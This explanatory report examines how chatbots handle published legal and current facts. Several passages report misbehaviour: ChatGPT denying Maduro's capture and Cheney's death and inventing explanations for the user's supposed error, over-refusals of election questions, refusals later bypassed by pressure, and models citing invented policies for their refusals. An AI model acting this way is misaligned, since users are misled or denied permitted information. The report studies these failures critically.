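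Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, the only kind of reply with a significant effect was affirmation followed by an indirect objection, which the researchers had expected to work less well. The replies were also real model outputs rather than edited versions of one text, so they may have differed in more than their phrasing. Neither point makes vague corrections a good way to inform people, but the study doesn't establish that blunt wording works best for everyone.

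When the researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", the models objected to false statements more often, and in English some did so as often as when the user had asked directly. But models sometimes objected to true statements too, which would also be a failure on a question about a published rule.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no separate category for evasive replies. They are closest to "no answer", but arguably worse, because a user who reads "I don't know" at least knows to look elsewhere.

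The ranking has no numbers, but the calculation for when a guess is worthwhile also works for when to drop a hedge. If hedging a wrong answer helps three times as much as hedging a right one hurts, plain wording is better above 75% confidence. If it helps 19 times as much, the threshold is 95%. The higher threshold fits OpenAI's guidance that models should express doubt more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does.

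Some of the document's examples apply well to regulation. One asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", a string that a standard formula produces and many web pages reproduce. If a model gives the correct string but adds "If I remember correctly", OpenAI treats the hedge as a minor fault. If the model has not memorised a word's hash, it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong string is a violation even if the model adds "I believe". In another example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the model should search the web instead of repeating a census figure that is probably out of date. If a model can look up a regulation's commencement date, it can likewise do that instead of hedging.

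OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, not a claim that its models already follow it. The notes also describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing in response to user feedback. That suggests users had found the caveats annoying, though the notes give no figures for how common they were.

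Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is the corresponding document for Claude. It doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialised models, so a specialised product may not follow the same norms as the general chatbot.

### Is caution justified on legal questions?

Legal questions justify more caution from a model than most other questions do. A wrong date can lead to a fine or a lost claim, and the model's training data may not include a recent postponement. A short, confident answer also gives users no reason to mention a relevant fact they left out.

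In many places only qualified people may give certain kinds of legal advice, so developers also have an obvious interest in keeping their chatbots from giving it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists among the rules of an earlier version of the spec that models should provide information without giving regulated advice.

A warning on every legal answer would cover all the wrong ones, including the three quarters that carried no hedge in the results from Sadi and colleagues. It would also cover all the right ones, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, and readers couldn't use it to tell which answers to check. Some people might respond by checking everything, which would be a real benefit, but others will learn to skip the warning. The case for a universal warning is also only a case for adding a disclaimer to the answer, not for leaving the answer out.

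None of these reasons justifies vagueness about a published date. The 15-day limit applies to spills found from 1 January 2026, and anyone can read that in the amendment. Whether a leak into a sealed tray counts as a "spill" depends on how the law applies to one operator's facts, so caution is appropriate there. A model that has just retrieved the current text should give the date and point to the provision. A model answering from memory can give the date it remembers and say what might have changed since. If it doesn't remember a date, it should say that it doesn't know.

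A vague reply is also risky. An operator who finds a spill in March 2026 and reads that new limits usually take effect after a transitional period may conclude that she still has 30 days.

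## Refusing to confirm published facts: denied events and restricted subjects

A chatbot can reject a fact the user already knows, either because its training data contain nothing about it or because its developer has restricted the subject. The best-documented recent denial concerns the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. The evidence on restrictions comes mostly from politics and elections.

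### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Explosions sounded over Caracas at around 2 am local time, according to the WIRED article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Fortune (2026) reported that President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later. The US attorney general, Pam Bondi, then posted about an indictment of Maduro and his wife in New York.

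Just under eight hours after the explosions in Venezuela, WIRED asked several chatbots why the US had invaded the country and captured Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's article. WIRED used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. It also tried Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. Perplexity answered that neither credible reporting nor official records supported the premise. Claude searched the web and corrected itself. Gemini also got the news right, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

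This was a public event and not a regulation, but a newly adopted law is also officially published on a particular date, and a model whose training data end earlier can't have learned of it. Laws may even be harder for chatbots, because a minor amendment may appear only on one official page and in a few newsletters, while an invasion fills the news within hours. A system may also be less likely to search when asked about a reporting period, because the question doesn't sound like news. On the other hand, a cut from 30 days to 15 is much less startling than an invasion, so a model has less reason to call it false.

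### From missing knowledge to denial

The version of ChatGPT WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The model's training data therefore contained nothing about an event more than 15 months later.

Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so chatbots don't search for every question. Automated routing determines when they do, based on signals in the prompt and its context, and the companies don't disclose how it works. On 3 January ChatGPT apparently answered from its training data. A Perplexity spokesman told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, the system therefore devoted fewer resources to the question and may have answered from old data.

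Without a search, the right answer was "I don't know". *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests how models handle missing evidence, gives them the rule that a lack of evidence justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Training data that end in September 2024 don't meet this condition, because they are at best complete for a different period.

Bayes' theorem gives the reason. For a claim that some event happened, and a model that finds no trace of it in memory:

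odds after = odds before × P(no trace if true) / P(no trace if false)

If the supposed event came after the cutoff, the model will find no trace of it whether or not it happened, so finding none doesn't change the odds. For an invasion before the cutoff, finding no trace would be strong evidence against it. If a real invasion had a 99% chance of leaving a trace, finding none would multiply the odds that it happened by 0.01. A minor regulation might have only a 30% chance of leaving a trace that the model can recall, so finding none would multiply the odds by 0.7, which lowers a 50% probability to 41%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a model's failure to recall an obscure rule is weak evidence against it, even when the rule is years old.

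Missing knowledge may be only part of the explanation. The training data also contained many statements that Maduro was president, and a model can produce "Maduro is still in power" directly from them.

Even replies that researchers count as abstention can contain a hint of denial. *SEAT* (2025) gives examples from a model asked about events after its cutoff. When asked whom Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on 11 April 2025, the model replied that it knew of no such meeting and that the user might have "incorrect or incomplete information". Witkoff had met Vladimir Putin. When asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on 16 January 2025, the model replied that it couldn't find anything and that the information might not be publicly available, although he had become prime minister of Bulgaria.

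Finally, the model may invent an explanation for the user's supposed mistake. ChatGPT suggested to WIRED that the question came from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or a confusion between sanctions and military action. It had no evidence of where the user had got the news. After the former US vice-president Dick Cheney died in November 2025, ChatGPT gave a similar explanation to a user who published the conversation on abernathyroad, a Substack newsletter. It maintained that Cheney was alive and attributed the news to satire, a misread obituary or misinformation. When the user pasted in a link to the *New York Times*, ChatGPT replied that an internal error had kept it from opening the page, and that there was still no credible evidence of his death. This is one person's transcript, so it doesn't show how common such exchanges are.

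When a chatbot wrongly denies that a regulation was adopted, the explanation it invents could do more damage than the denial. If it tells the operator with the chemical spill that her trade newsletter probably mistook a proposal for an adopted law, she may well believe it, because newsletters sometimes make that mistake.

### The dispute over "expected behavior"

The Tow Center disputed WIRED's view that the wrong answers were "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. When it put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that inconsistent decisions about when to search had caused the errors.

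One repeated question can't show how often these decisions fail. By 5 January the capture had been in the news for two days, which may have affected the routing, and OpenAI may have intervened. But those explanations also concern the search system rather than the training data, so they don't undermine the Tow Center's main point. In an article updated on 5 January, Republic World (2026) reported a separate test in which most chatbots answered accurately but ChatGPT still gave fabricated answers, which fits with inconsistent behavior.

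The two organisations also disagreed about responsibility. WIRED reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be "stuck in the past". The Tow Center objected that this leaves users to guess, from signals they can't see, when a system has failed to search. It argued that failing to use web search on a simple news question is "a product defect" if the company advertises the feature as a way to keep answers current.

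The Tow Center has the better argument, particularly about Perplexity, which promises real-time answers to any question. OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would choose when to search. But a training cutoff explains only why a model doesn't know about an event, not why it denies the event, since even a model with no search tool can tell the user when its training data end. The Tow Center is arguably too kind to Perplexity in describing its reply as technically accurate because it called Maduro president "as of late 2025". The same reply also included the undated claim that there had been no such invasion.

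Some later figures suggest that models can search reliably when a question is obviously about current events. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic ran the test on its own models, and it measured whether they searched, not whether they answered correctly. The published examples also all mention the 2026 midterms, which strongly hints that the question needs a search. Questions about public services probably look less like news, and Gemini 3 Flash seldom searched on those in *CIVI*.

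### Denials of official facts

There seems to be no well-sourced report from 2025 or 2026 of a chatbot telling a user that a real statute, rule change or official designation doesn't exist. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because journalists test chatbots on major news, and a user who believes a chatbot's false claim that an amendment doesn't exist has no reason to complain. However, researchers have found models rejecting true premises in tests on data-protection law.

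The nearest documented case concerns who held an office. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that accompany every conversation) stating that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's training cutoff combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. If he is right, the model could have treated a user's statement that Trump was president as a repeat of that false claim.

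Anthropic dropped the sentence from the prompt in April 2026 for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026. Developers can correct one famous fact by adding a sentence to the prompt, but they could not do this for every amended regulation.

A general instruction is more practical. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, September 2026) tells the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without a search, and to direct the user to web search. Such a reply still leaves a true claim unconfirmed. This abstention is warranted if the user has turned search off, but not if the model could have searched.

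*Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), a copy that a user extracted and Anthropic did not publish, goes further by instructing the model to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world. It gives "whether a law still applies" as an example of something training data can't settle. If the copy is genuine, the instruction covers many questions about regulation. Outsiders can't easily check whether it is genuine, because Anthropic's published prompts leave out the guidelines on web search, as Willison found when he examined a later one.

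In an older example, from early 2024, researchers and election officials asked five models where to vote in ZIP code 19121, a part of Philadelphia. Gemini replied that no voting precinct in the United States had that code, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). It had apparently treated the ZIP code as a precinct number. Someone who believed the reply could have concluded that there was nowhere to vote.

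### Political restrictions in Chinese models

Some refusals have little to do with missing knowledge. China's rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many of these services to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five from the United States on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that the government had censored on social media. They asked most of the models the full set of questions in 100 separate conversations.

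When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate among the American models was 2.8%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models also gave more answers that Pan and Xu class as completely inaccurate because they lack the key parts of the correct answer. Their rates ranged from about 8 to 22%, with DeepSeek highest, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models.

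Some of these inaccurate answers were denials. Asked about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Other answers were evasive. Asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Others were made up, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

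Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the differences. Decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese internet, so a model could lack information about an event even if nobody instructed it to withhold any. Missing information probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because changing the language from Chinese to English made much less difference than changing the country of origin, and the gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, also refused far less than the others, but its academic origins may account for that.

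The measurements can't fully separate policy from ignorance either. The researchers detected refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry", but the list also included "I do not know", so a model that lacked the information would count as refusing. A long denial, such as the one about Wei, could instead be counted as an inaccurate answer. Most of the models date from 2023 and the rest from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

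Restrictions can also affect questions that seem harmless. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The same kind of filter could plausibly block a question about the deadline in a politically sensitive law.

### Restrictions on election questions

American companies also restrict which subjects their chatbots will discuss. In March 2024 Google announced limits on the election questions Gemini would answer. When WIRED later asked who had won the 2020 US presidential election, Gemini replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question", and Microsoft's Copilot replied that it couldn't respond to the topic. ChatGPT, Llama and Claude all named Joe Biden. PJ Media's *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* (2024), which reports the test, adds that Gemini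 and Copilot also declined questions about every other US election, including the first. A lack of training data can't explain these refusals, since the result of the first American presidential election must appear in the data many times.

Google confirmed to Marinov that the restriction was deliberate, as reported in *Don't Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections*, an investigation by the German newsroom Correctiv. The policy also covered news that wasn't about voting. When asked about the 2024 attempt on Trump's life, Gemini replied that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now", Fox Business reported in *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

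By autumn 2026, Google had begun to allow answers to election questions, and the leading companies were increasingly including election information in their replies, according to Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) in *AI Election Policy*. According to Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Gemini can direct users to polling places and registration deadlines, using data from state and local governments and Democracy Works, a voting-information organisation. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar feature in ChatGPT, with links to official sources. Claude shows a banner that directs users to a voting-information service. Prem and Kshirsagar found no election policy specific to the chatbots of Meta, xAI or Microsoft. They compared published policies and did not test how well those policies work.

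Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy, tested seven chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote. In October 2026 it found that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). On these questions Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers sent some of their questions through a programming interface. The researchers replied that they had compared results with and without the interface and found them similar.

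Registration deadlines are regulatory facts, so this is a fair test of what happens when a company lifts a restriction on them. Most answers were right, and a refusal would have withheld them. But a voter who gets a refusal and a link can still find the deadline, while one who is given too late a date may register too late to vote. Which policy is better depends largely on how many people would follow the link, which the study didn't measure. Showing the official information in the reply, as OpenAI now does, avoids much of the problem if the model reproduces it correctly.

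Companies still restrict chatbots from recommending candidates, but not very effectively. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all of them declined at first. When NPR wrote that the user was in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI listed candidates to match the user's politics. The study's researchers call these "leaky refusals". A chatbot's statement that it can't do something is therefore poor evidence of what it can do.

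### Similar wording from ignorance, doubt and policy

The wording of a refusal is also a poor guide to its cause. Analytics Insight quotes a version of Gemini's election message that includes a statement that it can make mistakes. Gemini gave the message because of a rule about elections, even when the answer was certain, but the mention of mistakes makes it read like an expression of doubt.

| Reply, in condensed form | What it resembles | Probable cause |
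|---|---|---|
| "I'm still learning how to answer this." (Gemini on elections) | Ignorance | Policy |
| "I can make mistakes sometimes." (Gemini on elections) | Doubt | Policy |
| "I couldn't find any information." (the model in *SEAT*) | A failed search | Ignorance |
| "Official records do not support this." (Perplexity on Maduro) | A completed check | Old data |
| "There is no official information that he is an activist." (a Chinese model on Wei) | A completed check | Policy or gaps in the training data |

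A model can give the same polite refusal, such as "I can't confirm that", whether it has no information about a subject, has only a little, or has been instructed to avoid it. A company may also prefer modest wording for a restriction, since "still learning" sounds less provocative than admitting that it has chosen not to answer.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) warns that a model's account of its own refusal is not a reliable explanation of it. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a test in which ten models were asked for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about places with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about permissive ones. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, and then wrote the same kind of flyer about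 Donald Trump or King Charles III. As far as the Board could tell, the policies didn't exist. The test covered political writing, but there is little reason to expect better explanations when a model declines to confirm a fact.

If a chatbot tells the operator "I can't confirm that any such amendment exists", its training data may end too early to include the amendment. It may also have learned a little about the proposal but nothing about its adoption, or it may have been instructed to be careful with legal questions. A web search would fix the first problem and probably the second, but it wouldn't remove the instruction.

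## Amended German statutes: applying the wrong version of a rule

A chatbot that finds an amendment through web search must still determine which version of the rule governs the user's case. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Max Prior, Andreas Schultz and Matthias Grabmair of the Technical University of Munich tested this with 312 questions about German federal law whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies. Models answering from memory did badly on recent amendments, and web search helped some of them far more than others. The systems that did best discarded every version not in force on the relevant date before giving the model any text.

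### Law that is too old and law that is too new

In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another home, so on 20 February he emails the landlord to object on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand.

Section 574b of the German Civil Code requires a tenant's objection to the termination of a lease to be in "text form", meaning a legible statement on a durable medium that names the sender. An email qualifies. Before 2025 the section required "written form", which means a handwritten signature, so an email would have been invalid. According to the legal publisher Haufe, an act to reduce bureaucracy relaxed the requirement on 1 January 2025. If a landlord rejects an objection because it was emailed, a model that knows only the old wording will say the landlord is right,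 and the tenant may give up an objection that he made correctly.

The researchers call this *post-cutoff staleness*, and 115 of the questions test for it. A further 113 test for the opposite mistake, *recency bias*, in which a model applies the newer rule to a case that the older one governs. In one of these, set on 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The order was unlawful because the Code of Criminal Procedure has let the police order such a sample themselves only since 24 August 2017.

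Answering the other 84 questions requires several provisions, at least one in an earlier version. For example, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. Several sections of the Commercial Code establish that he is liable, and one of them capped his liability at €1 million at the time. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies the current text will conclude that the company can recover the full €1.2 million.

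### Writing and grading the questions

Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past consolidated statutes, so the researchers took dated versions of six statutes from buzer.de, a private website. Gemini 3 Pro Preview selected amendments that changed something substantive, such as a deadline or an amount, and wrote a case around each one, dated so that a particular version applied. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed the resulting 697 questions and rejected more than half. Some of the rejected questions involved purely editorial amendments or had the same answer under both versions, and others had legal errors in the expected answer.

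The remaining questions are still tidier than what a tenant would type, because they state the relevant facts and always include a date. Thirty-nine of them share an amendment with another question, so the sample is slightly less varied than its size suggests.

ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the questions about recent amendments, because their training data ended before the researchers' cutoff of 1 November 2024. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered the questions about older law. Each model answered in four settings: closed-book, with web search, and with two kinds of date-filtered retrieval. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version of the law it applied.

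To check the judge, a legal expert independently scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.853 and differed by 0.12 on average. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.75 out of 1. It was highest on whether the outcome was right (0.86) and lowest on whether the answer relied on the right provisions (0.55). Agreement was also lower for closed-book and web-search answers (0.59 to 0.64) than for answers based on date-filtered retrieval (0.73 to 0.81), so small differences between closed-book and web-search scores don't mean much. The gap between closed-book answers and date-filtered retrieval on recent amendments is far too large for scoring errors of this size to explain.

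*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports a similar test on French tax law that used fixed rules instead of a model judge to grade answers. The paper argues that a model judge can share the bias it is supposed to detect, because it may accept an out-of-date figure that matches its own memory. This risk seems smaller in the German study, where the judge compared each answer with an expected answer that experts had reviewed.

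The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model earned full marks for the outcome, with the number of refusals in brackets.

| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendments (115) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% (0) | 47% (0) | 83% (2) | 83% (1) |
| Recent amendments (115) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% (22) | 63% (0) | 83% (2) | 87% (0) |
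| Older law (113) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% (1) | 47% (0) | 73% (15) | 73% (11) |
| Older law (113) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% (25) | 64% (0) | 81% (1) | 79% (0) |
| Older law (113) | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% (19) | 40% (1) | 44% (1) | 50% (2) |
| Older law, several provisions (84) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% (3) | 39% (0) | 62% (12) | 57% (20) |
| Older law, several provisions (84) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% (11) | 64% (0) | 79% (0) | 74% (0) |
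| Older law, several provisions (84) | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% (14) | 30% (1) | 45% (2) | 39% (2) |

### Worse than a coin toss

On recent amendments, the closed-book models averaged 0.08 to 0.21 on reasoning and on applying the right version of a rule. With web search, the averages on the four criteria ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, and with date-filtered retrieval they ranged from 0.78 to 0.88.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 28 of the 115 outcomes right (24.35%) and refused 22 times. Excluding refusals, it was right on 28 of 93 questions, or about 30%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time, and would get 28 or fewer out of 93 only about once in 10,000 attempts.

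The model must therefore have had information that made it more likely to answer wrongly. The researchers had rejected questions with the same answer under both versions, so the old rule always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that applied the old rule every time would score 0% on these questions.

Let *c* be the share of answers that are right, *o* the share that follow the old rule, and *n* the share that follow the new one. If the rest are guesses and half of those are right, then:

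*c* = *n* + (1 − *o* − *n*) / 2, so *o* − *n* = 1 − 2*c*

With *c* at 0.30, the difference is 0.40, so answers based on the old rule must outnumber answers based on the new one by about 40 in every 100, however many of the rest are guesses. For ChatGPT-5.1, which answered every question and got 40% right, the difference is 20 in every 100.

This calculation assumes that every question is yes-or-no, but Prior and colleagues describe only "many" of them that way. If 40% of the questions asked for something like an amount, which a guess would almost never get right, pure guessing would also score about 30%. So the low score is a reason to suspect stale answers, but it isn't proof by itself.

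ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 46 times but earned full marks for using the current version of the rule only 16 times, so at least 30 of its right outcomes didn't rest fully on that version. Neither model earned full marks for reasoning on any question. The researchers report that in most cases the models confidently applied the superseded provision.

The refusals are harder to interpret because the prompt required the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to return a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. In the closed-book setting there were no texts, so a model that took the instruction literally would have refused all 115 questions. Claude probably gave some of its 22 refusals because it was following the prompt, not because it recognised a gap in its knowledge. They were warranted either way, since the model couldn't see the current law, but the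 count is a poor guide to how often Claude would decline in an ordinary conversation. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, even though it had the same instruction.

The label "post-cutoff" is also not quite exact. The researchers selected amendments by the date they took effect, but legislatures often adopt amendments earlier. The act that changed the tenancy rule is dated 23 October 2024 (Arnold, 2024, *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*) and appeared in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) on 29 October, three days before the cutoff. A model could in principle have seen the new wording in training and still have given the old rule because it had seen the old one far more often.

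### Why web search tends to find current law

Web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's share of correct outcomes on recent amendments from 24% to 63%, but raised ChatGPT-5.1's only from 40% to 47%. Both models could search but were not required to, so ChatGPT may have gained less because it searched less.

Another reason search is less reliable on older law is that the pages a model finds will mostly explain the current rule. Under the current rule, for example, the police may order a blood sample from a drunk driver. A model that applies this rule to a driver stopped in March 2017, before the amendment, will give the wrong answer.

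Part of the problem is that the German justice ministry's website offers almost all federal legislation, but only in the latest version (*Measuring Law Over Time*, 2021). Search systems can also treat a recent date as a sign of relevance. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text, and language models ranked the "newer" passages higher.

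Even a search engine with no preference for new pages could easily return the wrong version of a provision, because successive versions look alike. Cymbler and colleagues give the example of article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 28% in 2020 and 25% from 2022. The article number and most of the wording stayed the same, so a search for similar text can't identify the version the user needs. A date in the query would help, but Fan, Zhou and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a study of Chinese law, that search agents rarely include one.

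To test for recency bias, Prior and colleagues split the questions about older law at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of their dates. Overall, the models scored about 0.04 to 0.06 higher on the later cases. The only statistically significant differences came with web search, where scores on the later cases were about 0.20 to 0.24 higher.

The researchers conclude that search engines favour fresh content. That's plausible, but every question in this comparison, including the later ones, required a superseded version. Part of the gap may arise because there is so little online about the law of 2006 that a search finds nothing useful.

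### Removing the wrong versions first

The date filter avoids this competition between versions. For the tenancy question it works as follows:

1. A text-matching pattern extracts the date from the question, here February 2025.
2. The model identifies the statute, here the Civil Code.
3. The system keeps only the versions in force on that date. The old section 574b stopped applying at the end of 2024, so the system discards it and keeps the one that began on 1 January 2025.
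4. The system looks for relevant sections among those that remain. One variant compares the question with passages of the statute, using numerical representations of their meaning, and takes the six closest. The other shows the model the table of contents and lets it choose.
5. The model reads the full text of the selected sections and answers.

The two variants did about equally well on recent amendments, which suggests that the filter matters more than the search method. Removing the filter for a subset of the questions lowered accuracy substantially.

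Giving a model every version of a rule with its date and letting it choose is risky. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested four models on 50 cases in which official advice or law had changed. Each model was given the same old document twice, once with a question dated while the document was valid and once with a question dated afterwards. Changing the date made little difference to the answers. Stating when the old document stopped applying worked far better with the two large models. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A system that can't remove old versions should therefore at least label each one with its end date.

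Filtering still leaves many errors. On recent amendments, the filtered systems earned full marks for reasoning on only about half the questions. Even with the filter, DeepSeek v3.2 got at most 50% of the outcomes right on older law, so not every model answers reliably when given the correct text.

ChatGPT-5.2's results are lower partly because it often refused to answer. Using the table of contents, it was right on 82 of 113 questions about older law, or 73% if its 15 refusals count as wrong. It was right on 84% of the questions it answered, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 82%. The totals don't show how many of its refusals were warranted.

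Cymbler and colleagues report a much higher figure for French tax law. Eleven models averaged 98.3% when retrieval selected the version in force on the date in the question, and 2.7% when they could retrieve only current law. The 2.7% is low by design, because the researchers kept only questions that no model could answer from memory, and the current text lacked the right figure for all but one of the 209. The 98.3% is more informative, because it shows that models rarely misread the right version once they have it. The task was easier than the German one, however, because the models only had to find the article and a number, not decide a case.

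A filter can select the wrong version of a rule if it receives the wrong date. Suppose the landlord had given notice on 20 December 2024 and the tenant had emailed his objection on 5 January 2025. The study's expected answer depends on the date of the objection, so the new rule would apply. A pattern that extracted the first date in the question would give the model only the old rule. If the tenant gave no date at all, the system would have to ask for one or assume that he meant today.

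The records the filter relies on can also be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested models that review citations of internet standards, using a list of which documents had replaced which. When the list wrongly showed a replaced document as in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the outdated citation in 1 of 24 cases. It caught 23 of 24 when it had only the texts of the two documents and no list. A legal assistant that relies on a faulty list of versions could likewise cite a repealed provision as if it were still in force.

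If a filter finds no version for the date, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that the system state that none was in force rather than fall back on the current one. The developer also needs a collection that includes old law, such as the one behind *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark.

Some rules need no such collection because a model can find the earlier requirements in the current text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes the German rules on how many complex operations a hospital must perform each year. The current version still states that the minimum for pancreatic surgery was 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024.

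### Newer models and the pull of familiar law

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the German study. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026 and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the recommended replacement, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers will lose access to it in April 2027. GPT-5.2 was not on OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns in November 2026. DeepSeek replaced V3.2 with V4 in April 2026 and released V4.1-Flash in September, according to its *Change Log*.

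A model with more recent training data may well answer correctly that a German tenant can object by email, but the newer data does not prevent it from applying the new law to events that predate it.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* found that nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the mistake of applying the wrong version of a law. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The researchers gave the models the facts and claims from Chinese civil cases and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. The score was the number of correct choices divided by the number of provisions that either the court or the model had cited. Every model scored above 0.70 when the court had applied the new Code and below 0.25 when it had applied the older statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where an older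 statute governed.

These models answered without a web search, whereas the German study found recency bias mainly with search. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. The German study compared older cases with later ones, all under superseded law, while the Chinese study compared superseded law with current law. The German closed-book results on single provisions don't show a strong bias toward either version of the law. Excluding refusals, the three models got between 45% and 50% of the outcomes right, about what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. The German questions also mention a date in a short set of facts, which may have led the models to take it into account.

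When asked whether a quoted provision came from the Code or its predecessor, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time, so missing knowledge of the old statutes doesn't explain the Chinese results. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 0.14 to about 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from under 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13.

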